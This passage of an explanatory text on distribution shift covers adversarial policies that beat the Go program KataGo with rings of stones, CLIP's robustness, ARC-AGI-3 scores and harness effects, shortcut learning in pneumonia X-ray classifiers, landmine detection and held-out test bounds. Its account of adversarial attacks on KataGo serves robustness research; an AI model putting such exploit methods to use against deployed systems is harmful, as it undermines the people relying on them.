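| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with a very small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
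| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring with a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, gets KataGo to give up two stones in an exchange that only works if it can then recapture one. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a signal that marks the forbidden moves. The attack is less effective when KataGo searches more deeply.

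The nine rounds partly protected KataGo. As long as it used some search, it lost only a few per cent of its games against attacks it had trained on. The long-ring attack, which someone without access to the earlier rounds could have developed, worked at 512 visits but almost never at 4,096. But the adversary that won 42% of games at 65,536 visits had used only about a quarter as much computing power as the program it beat.

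The vision transformer's losses are evidence against the part of Wu's theory that attributes the weakness to convolutions. The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this one without further training. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They consider self-play training a likely remaining cause, since all the affected programs share it, but deep learning in general is also a possible cause.

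Their results don't rule out better defences. In the repeated contest, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. If finding attacks took less computing power, KataGo could train against many more kinds of ring, which might eventually be enough to protect it. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training it against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of itself.

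### Whether the losses show a missing concept

Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, argues that the losses show a lack of conceptual depth. He had long wondered whether AlphaGo really understood Go or relied on a huge amount of data. He thinks Pelrine's wins show that we can never be sure such a system will generalize to new circumstances, and he sees the same problem in driverless cars and chatbots.

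The ring is a good example for his case. Beginners learn about liberties early, and the rule for counting them is the same for a group of any shape. An amateur who understands the rule can count the liberties of a large ring without having seen one before. KataGo kept losing even after its training included many rings, so a lack of examples doesn't fully explain its failure. Tseng and colleagues observe that the new rings differ from the old ones in ways that hardly matter to a person, yet learning to defend against one kind didn't reliably protect KataGo against the next.

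Others consider the weakness much narrower, because KataGo evaluates ordinary groups extremely well and so must have learned something close to the idea of a liberty. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring between KataGo's release in 2019 and their own work, although many enthusiasts and professionals used the program. Finding the weakness took a deliberate search, with unlimited practice against a fixed copy. In the forum thread, one participant objects that the human winners only carried out a plan that a computer had discovered. The original poster replies that chess players also prepare with computers and still get the credit when they win.

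How far to trust KataGo depends on how it is used. Someone reviewing ordinary games with it will rarely meet a ring of stones that it misjudges, because finding one takes a deliberate search. But anyone relying on it against a determined opponent has to assume that the opponent will search for one, much as the Russian army tries to find paint that confuses Ukrainian drones.

Other programs besides KataGo were affected. A participant in the thread who had claimed otherwise withdrew the claim after Wang described the results against other programs. Wu had also entered ring positions into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged the positions.

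The narrower reading explains why KataGo wins nearly all ordinary games, and Marcus's explains why its defences carry over poorly from one ring to another. His conclusion about deep learning in general goes beyond this evidence, because the programs in these tests all learned by much the same kind of self-play. A fairer test would be to train a strong program against a population of different opponents, then give an adversary the same opportunity to find its weaknesses. If the adversary could still win by using rings, self-play would be a less likely explanation.

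The comparison with people is also uneven because nobody can make a fixed copy of a professional and play against it until a weakness appears. People may therefore have exploitable blind spots that no one has found. But a professional who lost a large ring of stones would probably watch for the trick in the next game, while KataGo can lose to the same attack repeatedly because its parameters don't change during play. Tseng and colleagues propose programs that keep learning while an opponent probes them, which would at least force the attacker to keep finding new tricks.

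## Whether training on web-scale data removes the problem

KataGo learned only from its own games, so its training data contained almost no large rings of stones. A model trained on much of the internet has a far wider training distribution, which includes photographs of tanks in snow as well as on sand. Such models handle many changes that made earlier ones fail. It is harder to tell whether they generalise better or were just trained on more conditions. They still fail on some kinds of input that are mostly missing from the web.

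For models trained on web-scale data, "out-of-distribution" is harder to define, because an input can be new in different ways. A particular photograph may be new even though the model trained on thousands of similar ones. A whole kind of image may be missing from the training data, such as thermal drone video of military vehicles, which armed forces mostly don't release. Or the training data may contain every part of an input but not the combination. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders often can't check which of these applies.

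### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP is a vision model that OpenAI released in 2021. Most image classifiers of the time were trained on ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 classes. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) instead trained CLIP on 400 million images they collected from the internet, using the text that accompanied each image in place of a label made by hand.

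CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which train together:

1. Take a batch of N images with their captions.
2. The image network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the text network turns each caption into a list of the same length. The software scales every list so that its squares add up to 1.
3. For each image i and caption j, multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products. The result, s_ij, measures their similarity and lies between −1 and 1.
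4. Calculate the loss for image i as −log[ exp(c · s_ii) / Σ_j exp(c · s_ij) ], where c is a positive number that the model also learns. The loss is low when the image is much more similar to its own caption than to the other N − 1.
5. Do the same for each caption against all the images, average the losses, and adjust both networks to reduce the average.

This is a contrastive loss, since it depends on how the right pair compares with the wrong ones.

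To classify a vehicle, a user writes two captions, "a photo of a tank" and "a photo of a truck", and picks the one more similar to the image. If the similarities are 0.30 and 0.25, multiplying them by c = 100 gives scores of 30 and 25, which the softmax function converts to 99.3% confidence in "tank". Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model was not trained on labelled examples from the collection it is classifying.

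### Effective robustness

Comparing two models' accuracy on sketches or odd photographs can be misleading, because a model that is more accurate on ordinary photographs is usually more accurate on these too. Suppose that classifiers with 70% accuracy on ImageNet typically get 40% on sketches, and those with 80% typically get 50%. A new classifier that gets 80% on ImageNet and 50% on sketches is an improvement over the 70% classifiers, but it handles sketches no better than its ImageNet accuracy predicts. If it got 65% on sketches instead, it would be 15 percentage points more accurate on them than expected.

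Taori and colleagues, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), called the extra part effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(in-distribution accuracy)

where β is a curve fitted to many ordinary models. It gives the accuracy under shift that a model with that in-distribution accuracy would normally reach. In the example, the last classifier has an effective robustness of 65 − 50 = 15 percentage points.

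Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet, because the two had the same accuracy on ImageNet. They also tested both on five other image collections, which contain the same kinds of objects as ImageNet under different conditions.

| Test images | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New photographs collected in the same way | 64.3% | 70.1% |
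| Household objects at unusual angles and in unusual places | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Photographs chosen because a similar network got them wrong | 2.7% | 77.1% |

If ResNet-101 is typical of networks with its ImageNet accuracy, CLIP's effective robustness on sketches is about 35 points. CLIP still loses 16 points between ImageNet and the sketches, so a shift can harm even a model with high effective robustness. The last row exaggerates CLIP's advantage, because that collection was built from images that networks like ResNet-101 misclassify.

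The comparison is also slightly uneven. ImageNet's test photographs are in-distribution for ResNet-101, which may have learned patterns that help only on ImageNet and that CLIP had no chance to learn. When Radford and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's image features using ImageNet's labels, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9 points, but its average accuracy on the shifted collections fell slightly. The gain came from something specific to ImageNet rather than a better ability to recognise objects.

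### Better generalisation or wider data

One explanation for CLIP's results is that learning from language gives a network features that hold up better when the style or background changes. Another is that the web already contains sketches, cartoons and objects at odd angles, so these tests were out-of-distribution for ResNet-101 but not for CLIP.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to find out what made CLIP more robust than ordinary classifiers. CLIP differed from them in the size of its training set, the source of its images, its use of captions and its loss function. To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original online text for more than 460,000 ImageNet photographs, which let them train on the same pictures with either captions or class labels.

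Robustness changed substantially when the researchers replaced ImageNet's photographs with YFCC, a large collection from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Captions alone did not make the models robust, and neither the contrastive loss nor the number of images explained CLIP's gain in robustness. The researchers concluded that this robustness depends mainly on the choice of training distribution and that everything else has little or no effect. In their view, language matters mainly because it makes a large and varied collection easy to assemble.

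This rules out language as the main cause, but the data could still help in two ways. Varied data could include near-copies of the test images, or it could teach the network to ignore style and background, much as varied training levels helped the CoinRun agents.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether near-copies of test images in the training data explain CLIP's performance. They used a trained CLIP model to measure how similar two images are. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet, then deleted any image in a web collection that was more similar to the test image. For instance, if the ImageNet photograph closest to a sketch of a violin had a similarity of 0.7, they deleted every web image above 0.7. The remaining web images were no more similar to the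 test images than ImageNet's were.

CLIP models trained on the pruned collection lost little accuracy. They still generalised far better than ImageNet-trained models with matching performance, so near-copies can't account for most of the gain.

The pruning removed the images closest to each test image, but not every sketch. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, separated a web collection into natural photographs and renditions such as drawings and sculptures. CLIP models trained on only one style did much worse on the other. The researchers concluded that training examples in the same style as the test images explain a significant part of CLIP's performance, and they describe its apparent generalisation to new domains as an illusion.

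The two results are consistent. CLIP can recognise a sketch of a violin without having trained on a very similar sketch, but it benefits greatly from having trained on sketches of other things. "Illusion" is too strong a word, because applying what it learned from sketches of dogs to a sketch of a violin is useful generalisation. But people can generalise further, and this kind of generalisation would not help with a type of image that the web collection lacks altogether.

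So web photographs of snowy streets and forests might well help the Arctic drone's classifier recognise a tank in snow, even without any pictures of snowy tanks. They would probably help less if the drone used a thermal camera.

### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar games

Large language models have even wider training data than CLIP, so researchers usually have to invent new tasks to test them on something unfamiliar. François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 for this purpose. In the first two versions, a model must infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few example pairs, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the foundation that runs the tests, calls the third version the first major change of format.

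ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 environments.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. The baseline for each environment comes from the second-best of ten people playing it for the first time. If that person needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a actions, the model's score for the level is

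score = min(1, (h/a)²)

A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1%, and one that never finishes gets 0%. Later levels count more. A score of 62.7% could mean that a model finished every level but took about 26% more actions than the baseline, or that it matched the baseline on most levels and failed the rest.

Most people wouldn't score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would get 48% on the public games.

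When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.37%. The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, put the best score at 0.50%. The table shows how scores have risen on the provider-neutral harness that ARC Prize uses to compare companies. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's actions.

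| Month in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% |

The May figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the September figure from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November score is less certain. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small news site, reports it in a summary of results that the foundation released on 4 December.

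According to ARC Prize, Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game's state and plan its moves. This is closer to how the Schema Network played Breakout than to how the other Atari agents played. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, though the baseline player used in the score is stronger than the median tester.

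### The same model with and without its memory

On the day of Astra's release, ARC Prize published a second score for it, 99.9%. The difference came from the harness. On the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. On the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's software preserved the model's internal reasoning between requests and condensed the history when it grew too long (compaction).

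On the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium upwards. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points above its best Standard score. In runs that succeeded on both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) with the adapter.

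TNW also corrects a comparison that it and many other outlets had made between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI also reported in July that preserving Sol's memory through retained reasoning and compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Whether the adapter counts as outside help depends on what it contains. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use, as long as the company reports the settings and their cost. He still sees "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings.

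In an experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness that people had designed by hand for a particular environment. It scored 97.1% in that environment and 0% in one the designers hadn't prepared for, because the strategy they had supplied did not transfer. A memory feature that contains nothing about the games can't fail in the same way, and Astra still had to work out the rules, so TNW's headline gives the harness too much credit.

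The 99.9% figure may be fairer for comparing the model with people, because human players remember what they have tried, but the Standard figure is better for comparing companies. The games were equally unfamiliar to the model on both harnesses, so neither the jump from 62.7% to 99.9% nor the earlier one for Sol is evidence about distribution shift, and part of the apparent failure to handle novelty was due to forgetting.

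Newer models have also scored highly. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all in November 2026. The table doesn't list the harness, but its entry for GPT-6 is 99.95%, close to Astra's score with the Provider Adapter. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored only 70.3% on the Standard harness, and that Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on that harness and 97.5% with an adapter.

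### How new the games are

ARC Prize keeps the games behind its official scores off the public web, so Astra should not have been trained on them. They could still resemble its training data, because the format had been public since March and an early version had appeared in 2025. A developer could generate thousands of similar puzzle games and train on them. A new official game would then be like a new level of CoinRun, with unfamiliar details but drawn from nearly the same distribution as the training games.

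*ARC-AGI-3* states, as a lesson from earlier versions of the benchmark, that even carefully constructed static tests can become vulnerable to overfitting once training data targets them directly. Interactive games make it harder to memorise answers, but they don't prevent a company from training its models on similar games.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of practice contributed to the rise in scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public. It also reports results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3.

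On a Witness puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, which suggests it recognised the type of game. It scored below Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, but his tests can't show what Anthropic trained on. A result on a single puzzle could also be due to chance.

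ARC Prize instead attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. Both explanations could be true, because practice on many puzzle games may teach a model to explore and plan as well as to recognise a genre. Human testers have usually played video games too, so some familiarity doesn't disqualify a model. The scores would be misleading only if the skill disappeared as soon as the format changed.

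Outsiders can't settle this by the method that worked for CLIP, because only OpenAI can delete puzzle games from Astra's training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could delete the images that resembled the tests and train again because their web collection was public. The best available substitute is a new format that no developer has practised on. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. The first results should be more informative than later ones, when developers may have practised on the format.

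High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence that the best models can learn the rules of a new puzzle game from experience. They are much weaker evidence that a model can recognize a tank with snow on it. The games are built from simple abstract elements, and the model receives them without blur or sensor noise. The model can also try an action and see what happens, which a detector can't do when it receives one poor picture of a vehicle.

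### Models that do well on one format and fail on another

In ARC Prize's table, many recent models still score very low on ARC-AGI-3, including some that score high on the older grid puzzles.

| Model and date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, October | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta), October | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |
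| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines), November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have the same score on ARC-AGI-1 and differ by about two points on ARC-AGI-2, but they differ by 70 points on ARC-AGI-3. Someone choosing between them by their scores on the first two, which are grid puzzles, could not have predicted that gap. Effective robustness was designed to expose the same problem in image classifiers, where models with equal scores on the usual test could score very differently when the test data changed.

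The harness may account for some of the difference, since the table doesn't show which models ran with their own memory features. The squared score is also lower for slow play, so a model with 3% may have solved more than 3% of the levels. The interactive games require exploration and long-term planning, which the grid puzzles didn't test, so the low scores may be due more to models lacking these skills than to their failing to apply skills they already had in a new format.

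A small model can still do well. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the foundation's separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline. But its builders designed it for these games, so the score doesn't measure how well it would handle anything else.

### Chain of thought outside a known distribution

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage? A Data Distribution Lens* (August 2025), Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University tested whether this procedure works beyond the kinds of problem in the training data. To be certain what that data contained, they trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch on artificial tasks, such as shifting each letter in a string along the alphabet or moving the letters to new positions.

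Because the researchers had generated all the training data, they knew exactly what was out-of-distribution. They tested the models on new combinations of operations, on strings and chains of a different length, and on prompts with a different format. The models did very well on problems like those in training and got much worse as the problems became less similar. They often wrote fluent steps that led to a wrong answer. Further training on a small number of the new problems, the same remedy Project Maven used in the field, quickly restored their accuracy. Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning largely reproduces patterns from the training data.

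In a blog post that month, the software engineer Sean Goedecke replied that the models were far too small, and the letter tasks too unlike language, to support a conclusion about reasoning in large models. He argued that people also make mistakes when a familiar procedure changes, so a fair test would compare the models with people.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since strengthened his first objection, because they would be hard to explain if large models could only repeat familiar chains of reasoning, even allowing for practice on similar games. The experiment is still good evidence that a written explanation can look sound when the answer is wrong. A user can't rely on fluent steps to tell whether a problem is outside a model's training distribution, any more than an Air Force analyst could rely on the missile detector's 90% confidence.

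### Images that the web mostly lacks

CLIP was trained on 400 million images, but the CLIP paper reports that it did poorly on MNIST's handwritten digits, among the easiest tests in machine learning. Zero-shot CLIP was right only 88% of the time, worse than a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. Radford and colleagues searched the training data for similar images and found almost none.

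Poor performance on MNIST is easy to fix by adding digits to the training set. Overhead images of rare conditions are harder to obtain, and models with broad training still have trouble with them. Grounding DINO, which links images and text as CLIP does, lost accuracy between climate zones in the 2025 satellite benchmark. In 2026, Lehmann and colleagues tested encoders on images with artificial cloud. Most were large pretrained networks, and they also did badly.

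Neither result isolates the effect of web-scale training. Grounding DINO had further training on one climate zone before it was tested on another, and cloud also hides the ground from people. A more direct test would measure a pretrained model's accuracy on unusual images that trained analysts can read, such as thermal images of snow-covered vehicles, before and after adding a few hundred similar images to its training data. A sharp rise in accuracy would suggest that the model had mainly lacked examples.

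## Testing at new sites: chest X-rays and landmines

Buyers usually want to use a classifier somewhere other than where its developer measured its accuracy. Researchers working on chest X-rays and on landmines have tested their systems both on examples set aside from their own collections and on examples from new sites. The two sets of results differ enough to show that engineers can run a held-out test correctly and still miss a system's brittleness.

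### Pneumonia at an outside hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. No NIH or Mount Sinai patient appeared in both the training and test sets.

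The table gives each network's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect network.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
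| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. To catch at least 95% of the pneumonia cases, it would have wrongly flagged 29% of the images without pneumonia at the two hospitals and 77% in Indiana.

The network scored 0.931 on the combined images, but only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. It did better on the combined set because the hospitals had very different rates of pneumonia, 34.2% of images at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining their contents, gave an AUC of 0.861.

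Some arithmetic suggests how much this helped. About 92% of the pneumonia images in the combined test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. If someone draws one image of each kind at random, there is a 73% chance that the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. A network that always ranks Mount Sinai higher gets all of these pairs right. Both images come from Mount Sinai in 18.5% of pairs and from NIH in 6.8%, and in the remaining 1.7% the hospitals are reversed, so the network gets them wrong. If it ranks images within each hospital as well as the real network did, its AUC is

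0.730 × 1 + 0.185 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 + 0.017 × 0 = 0.929,

almost exactly the measured 0.931.

The combined test had exaggerated the network's ability to recognise pneumonia, which probably explains the drop from 0.931 to 0.815. The network did at least as well in Indiana as it had within either of its training hospitals. Other results in the table do suggest a real loss of skill. On Mount Sinai images, the network trained at NIH scored 0.695, while the one trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802.

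### Recognising the hospital

To use the hospital as a shortcut feature, a network has to recognise it from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Removing the tokens wouldn't have hidden the hospital. The researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, and on average 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

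They then tested whether networks use this information to predict pneumonia. They built five training sets, all with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
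| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, knowing which hospital an X-ray came from didn't help predict pneumonia, and the network did about equally well in both tests. The more the rates differed, the better the networks did at the training hospitals and the worse they did in Indiana. Little else changed between the training sets, so this is strong evidence that the networks relied on which hospital an X-ray came from.

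Training a classifier for a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common in the ward images (41.1%, compared with 32.8%), so a classifier could use the type of scanner to help predict pneumonia. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand.

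The evidence from Indiana is limited because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the score of 0.815 therefore runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The two networks that were each trained at a single hospital were not significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained. Some of the differences between hospitals may also be concept shift, because the labelling methods differed. People labelled the Indiana images, while a program labelled the Mount Sinai images from radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

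A more recent classifier did well on outside data. *Ensemble localized patch residual convolution neural networks for pneumonia detection* used X-rays from a women and children's hospital in Guangzhou, China. The researchers warn that results on images set aside from the same source can be too optimistic, so they also tested the classifier on a separate public collection, where it was 93% accurate, with an AUC of 0.94. This shows that pneumonia classifiers don't always fail on new data, although a test on one more collection is weak evidence about hospitals in general. It would also help to know where the collection's images came from, because if the pneumonia and normal images came from different clinics, differences between the clinics could have made the test easier.

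Tests on outside data used to be rare. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing*, cites a 2019 review that found them in only 6% of publications on AI in medical imaging. Another review, of 86 radiology algorithms, found that 81% were less accurate on outside data. That figure includes declines of any size, and chance alone would make about half of the algorithms look worse even if their true accuracy were unchanged.

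### Landmines in a nature preserve

The PFM-1, or butterfly mine, is a small, Soviet-designed plastic landmine that armies scatter from the air. Standard metal detectors can't pick up its casing. In *Deep Learning and Multiview-Based Detection of Scatterable PFM-1 Landmines* (2026), Karwandyar, Pingel and Nikulin trained YOLOv11, a common object detector, to find the mine in ordinary colour photographs.

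*Detecting plastic butterfly landmines from the air*, a summary by the security company Red Sky Alliance, describes how a team used several drones and phones to take more than 5,800 photographs of an inert mine around the campus of Binghamton University in New York State. The mine lay on bare ground, gravel, short grass, dead leaves or light snow. The team trained one detector on these images alone and another on the same images plus COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects.

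On validation images from the same collection, the detectors had a precision of 78–91% and a recall (the share of mines they found) of 76–88%. The researchers then collected separate images in new places and with other cameras, using the inert mine and painted 3D-printed replicas. On these images, precision was still 74–80%, but recall fell to 14–24%.

Rock-Torcivia reports that the detector trained only on mine images found 93% of the mines in a test split of the original collection, and 57% of its boxes were right. On the separate images, it found 24% of the mines, and 74% of its boxes were right. For every 100 mines, it went from 93 correct boxes and 70 false ones to 24 correct and 8 false. Its precision rose because it drew far fewer boxes, but the mines it missed would endanger anyone crossing the field. The recall of the detector trained with COCO fell from 85% to 14%, and its precision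 from 94% to 80%. Red Sky Alliance describes this detector as modestly better than the other on the new images, but only its precision was higher.

Poor replicas probably don't explain the low recall, because Rock-Torcivia reports that the detectors did slightly better on the replicas than on the inert mine. The scores for this comparison, 60% to 80%, are too high to come from the same test as the 14–24% recall. The detectors could have learned to rely on a Cyrillic letter cut into the inert mine, but then they should have found that mine more easily than the replicas.

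If the original collection shows only one mine, as Red Sky describes, its thousands of images contain far less variety than their number suggests. A random split then tests whether the detector can find the same object again in much the same places. The researchers changed the locations and cameras together, so the results can't separate the two effects. They also don't report a human score on the new images, and some of the missed mines may have been hard for a person to see.

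Even a recall this low could be useful for a first pass to decide whether an area might be mined, which is how Binghamton University (2026) describes the method. If a field contains 20 visible mines and the detector has a 24% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it has a 99.6% chance (1 − 0.76^20) of finding at least one. With three mines, the chance is only 56%. Detections also aren't independent in practice, because the same tall grass could hide all the mines. A detection is therefore a good reason to send in a demining team, but a field with no detections may still be mined.

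Separate tests are still uncommon in landmine detection. *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for detecting surface landmines, says that current out-of-distribution analysis is not enough to show whether detectors generalise across deployment conditions.

### What a held-out test guarantees

A held-out test does provide a mathematical guarantee. Suppose engineers test a finished classifier on n examples drawn independently from a distribution P. By Hoeffding's inequality,

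P(|measured error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

where the true error is the error under P. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). For n = 1,000 this is 0.043, so with 95% confidence the true error lies within about 4.3 percentage points of the measured error. If the classifier gets 5% of 1,000 desert photographs wrong, its error on all such photographs is probably between 0.7% and 9.3%.

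The inequality holds for any classifier, including one that relies entirely on a shortcut, but it applies only to the distribution that the test examples came from. Testing on a thousand or even a million desert photographs puts no limit on the error in snow.

The 4.3-point margin is also valid only if the examples are independent. Frames from a single drone flight are not, so the margin for a thousand of them would be much wider. The engineers also must not have used the test set to choose the classifier. If they test 100 classifiers on the same 1,000 examples and keep the best, a margin that covers all 100 is √(ln 4,000 / 2,000), or 6.4 points.

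### Splitting by image and splitting by site

Suppose a team has 1,000 X-rays from each of ten hospitals. For testing, it could set aside 2,000 images at random or all the images from two of the hospitals. Suppose also that its classifier is 95% accurate at hospitals that supplied training images and 75% accurate elsewhere, because it has learned which scanners go with which diagnosis.

With the random split, every hospital supplies about 800 training images and 200 test images. The measured accuracy is about 95%, with a margin of 3 points from Hoeffding's inequality. If the team sets aside two whole hospitals for testing instead, the measured accuracy is about 75%. Both results are correct, but the 95% applies to new patients at the ten hospitals, as long as nothing changes there, and the 75% is an estimate for an eleventh hospital.

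The number of images is much less important for the second question than the number of hospitals. Suppose a fraction f of all hospitals would be failures, meaning places where the classifier falls below an agreed standard. If the team tests it at k hospitals chosen at random, the probability that none of them is a failure is (1 − f)^k. The largest f that still gives this a 5% chance is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

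For ten hospitals, f is about 26%. So even if the classifier passes at all ten, it could still fail at up to about a quarter of hospitals, at 95% confidence. This limit is the same whether each hospital supplies 100 images or 100,000, because more images only make it clearer whether the classifier passed at that hospital.

| Randomly chosen sites, all passed | Share of sites that could still be failures |
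|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one of the ten hospitals fails, the bound rises to 39%. The combined test in the pneumonia study had 30,450 images, but they came from only two hospitals. If the images were independent, the margin of error on accuracy would be less than one percentage point.

Few teams can test at 59 sites, and they can rarely choose them at random. Hospitals that share their images tend to be large and well equipped, and an army tests where it has a range. A bound calculated from ten desert ranges applies to other desert ranges but not to the Arctic. When sites are scarce, it may be better to choose ones that differ as much as possible and report the result for each. An average can hide a failure at one site, since a classifier that scores 90% at nine sites and 40% at the tenth averages 85%.

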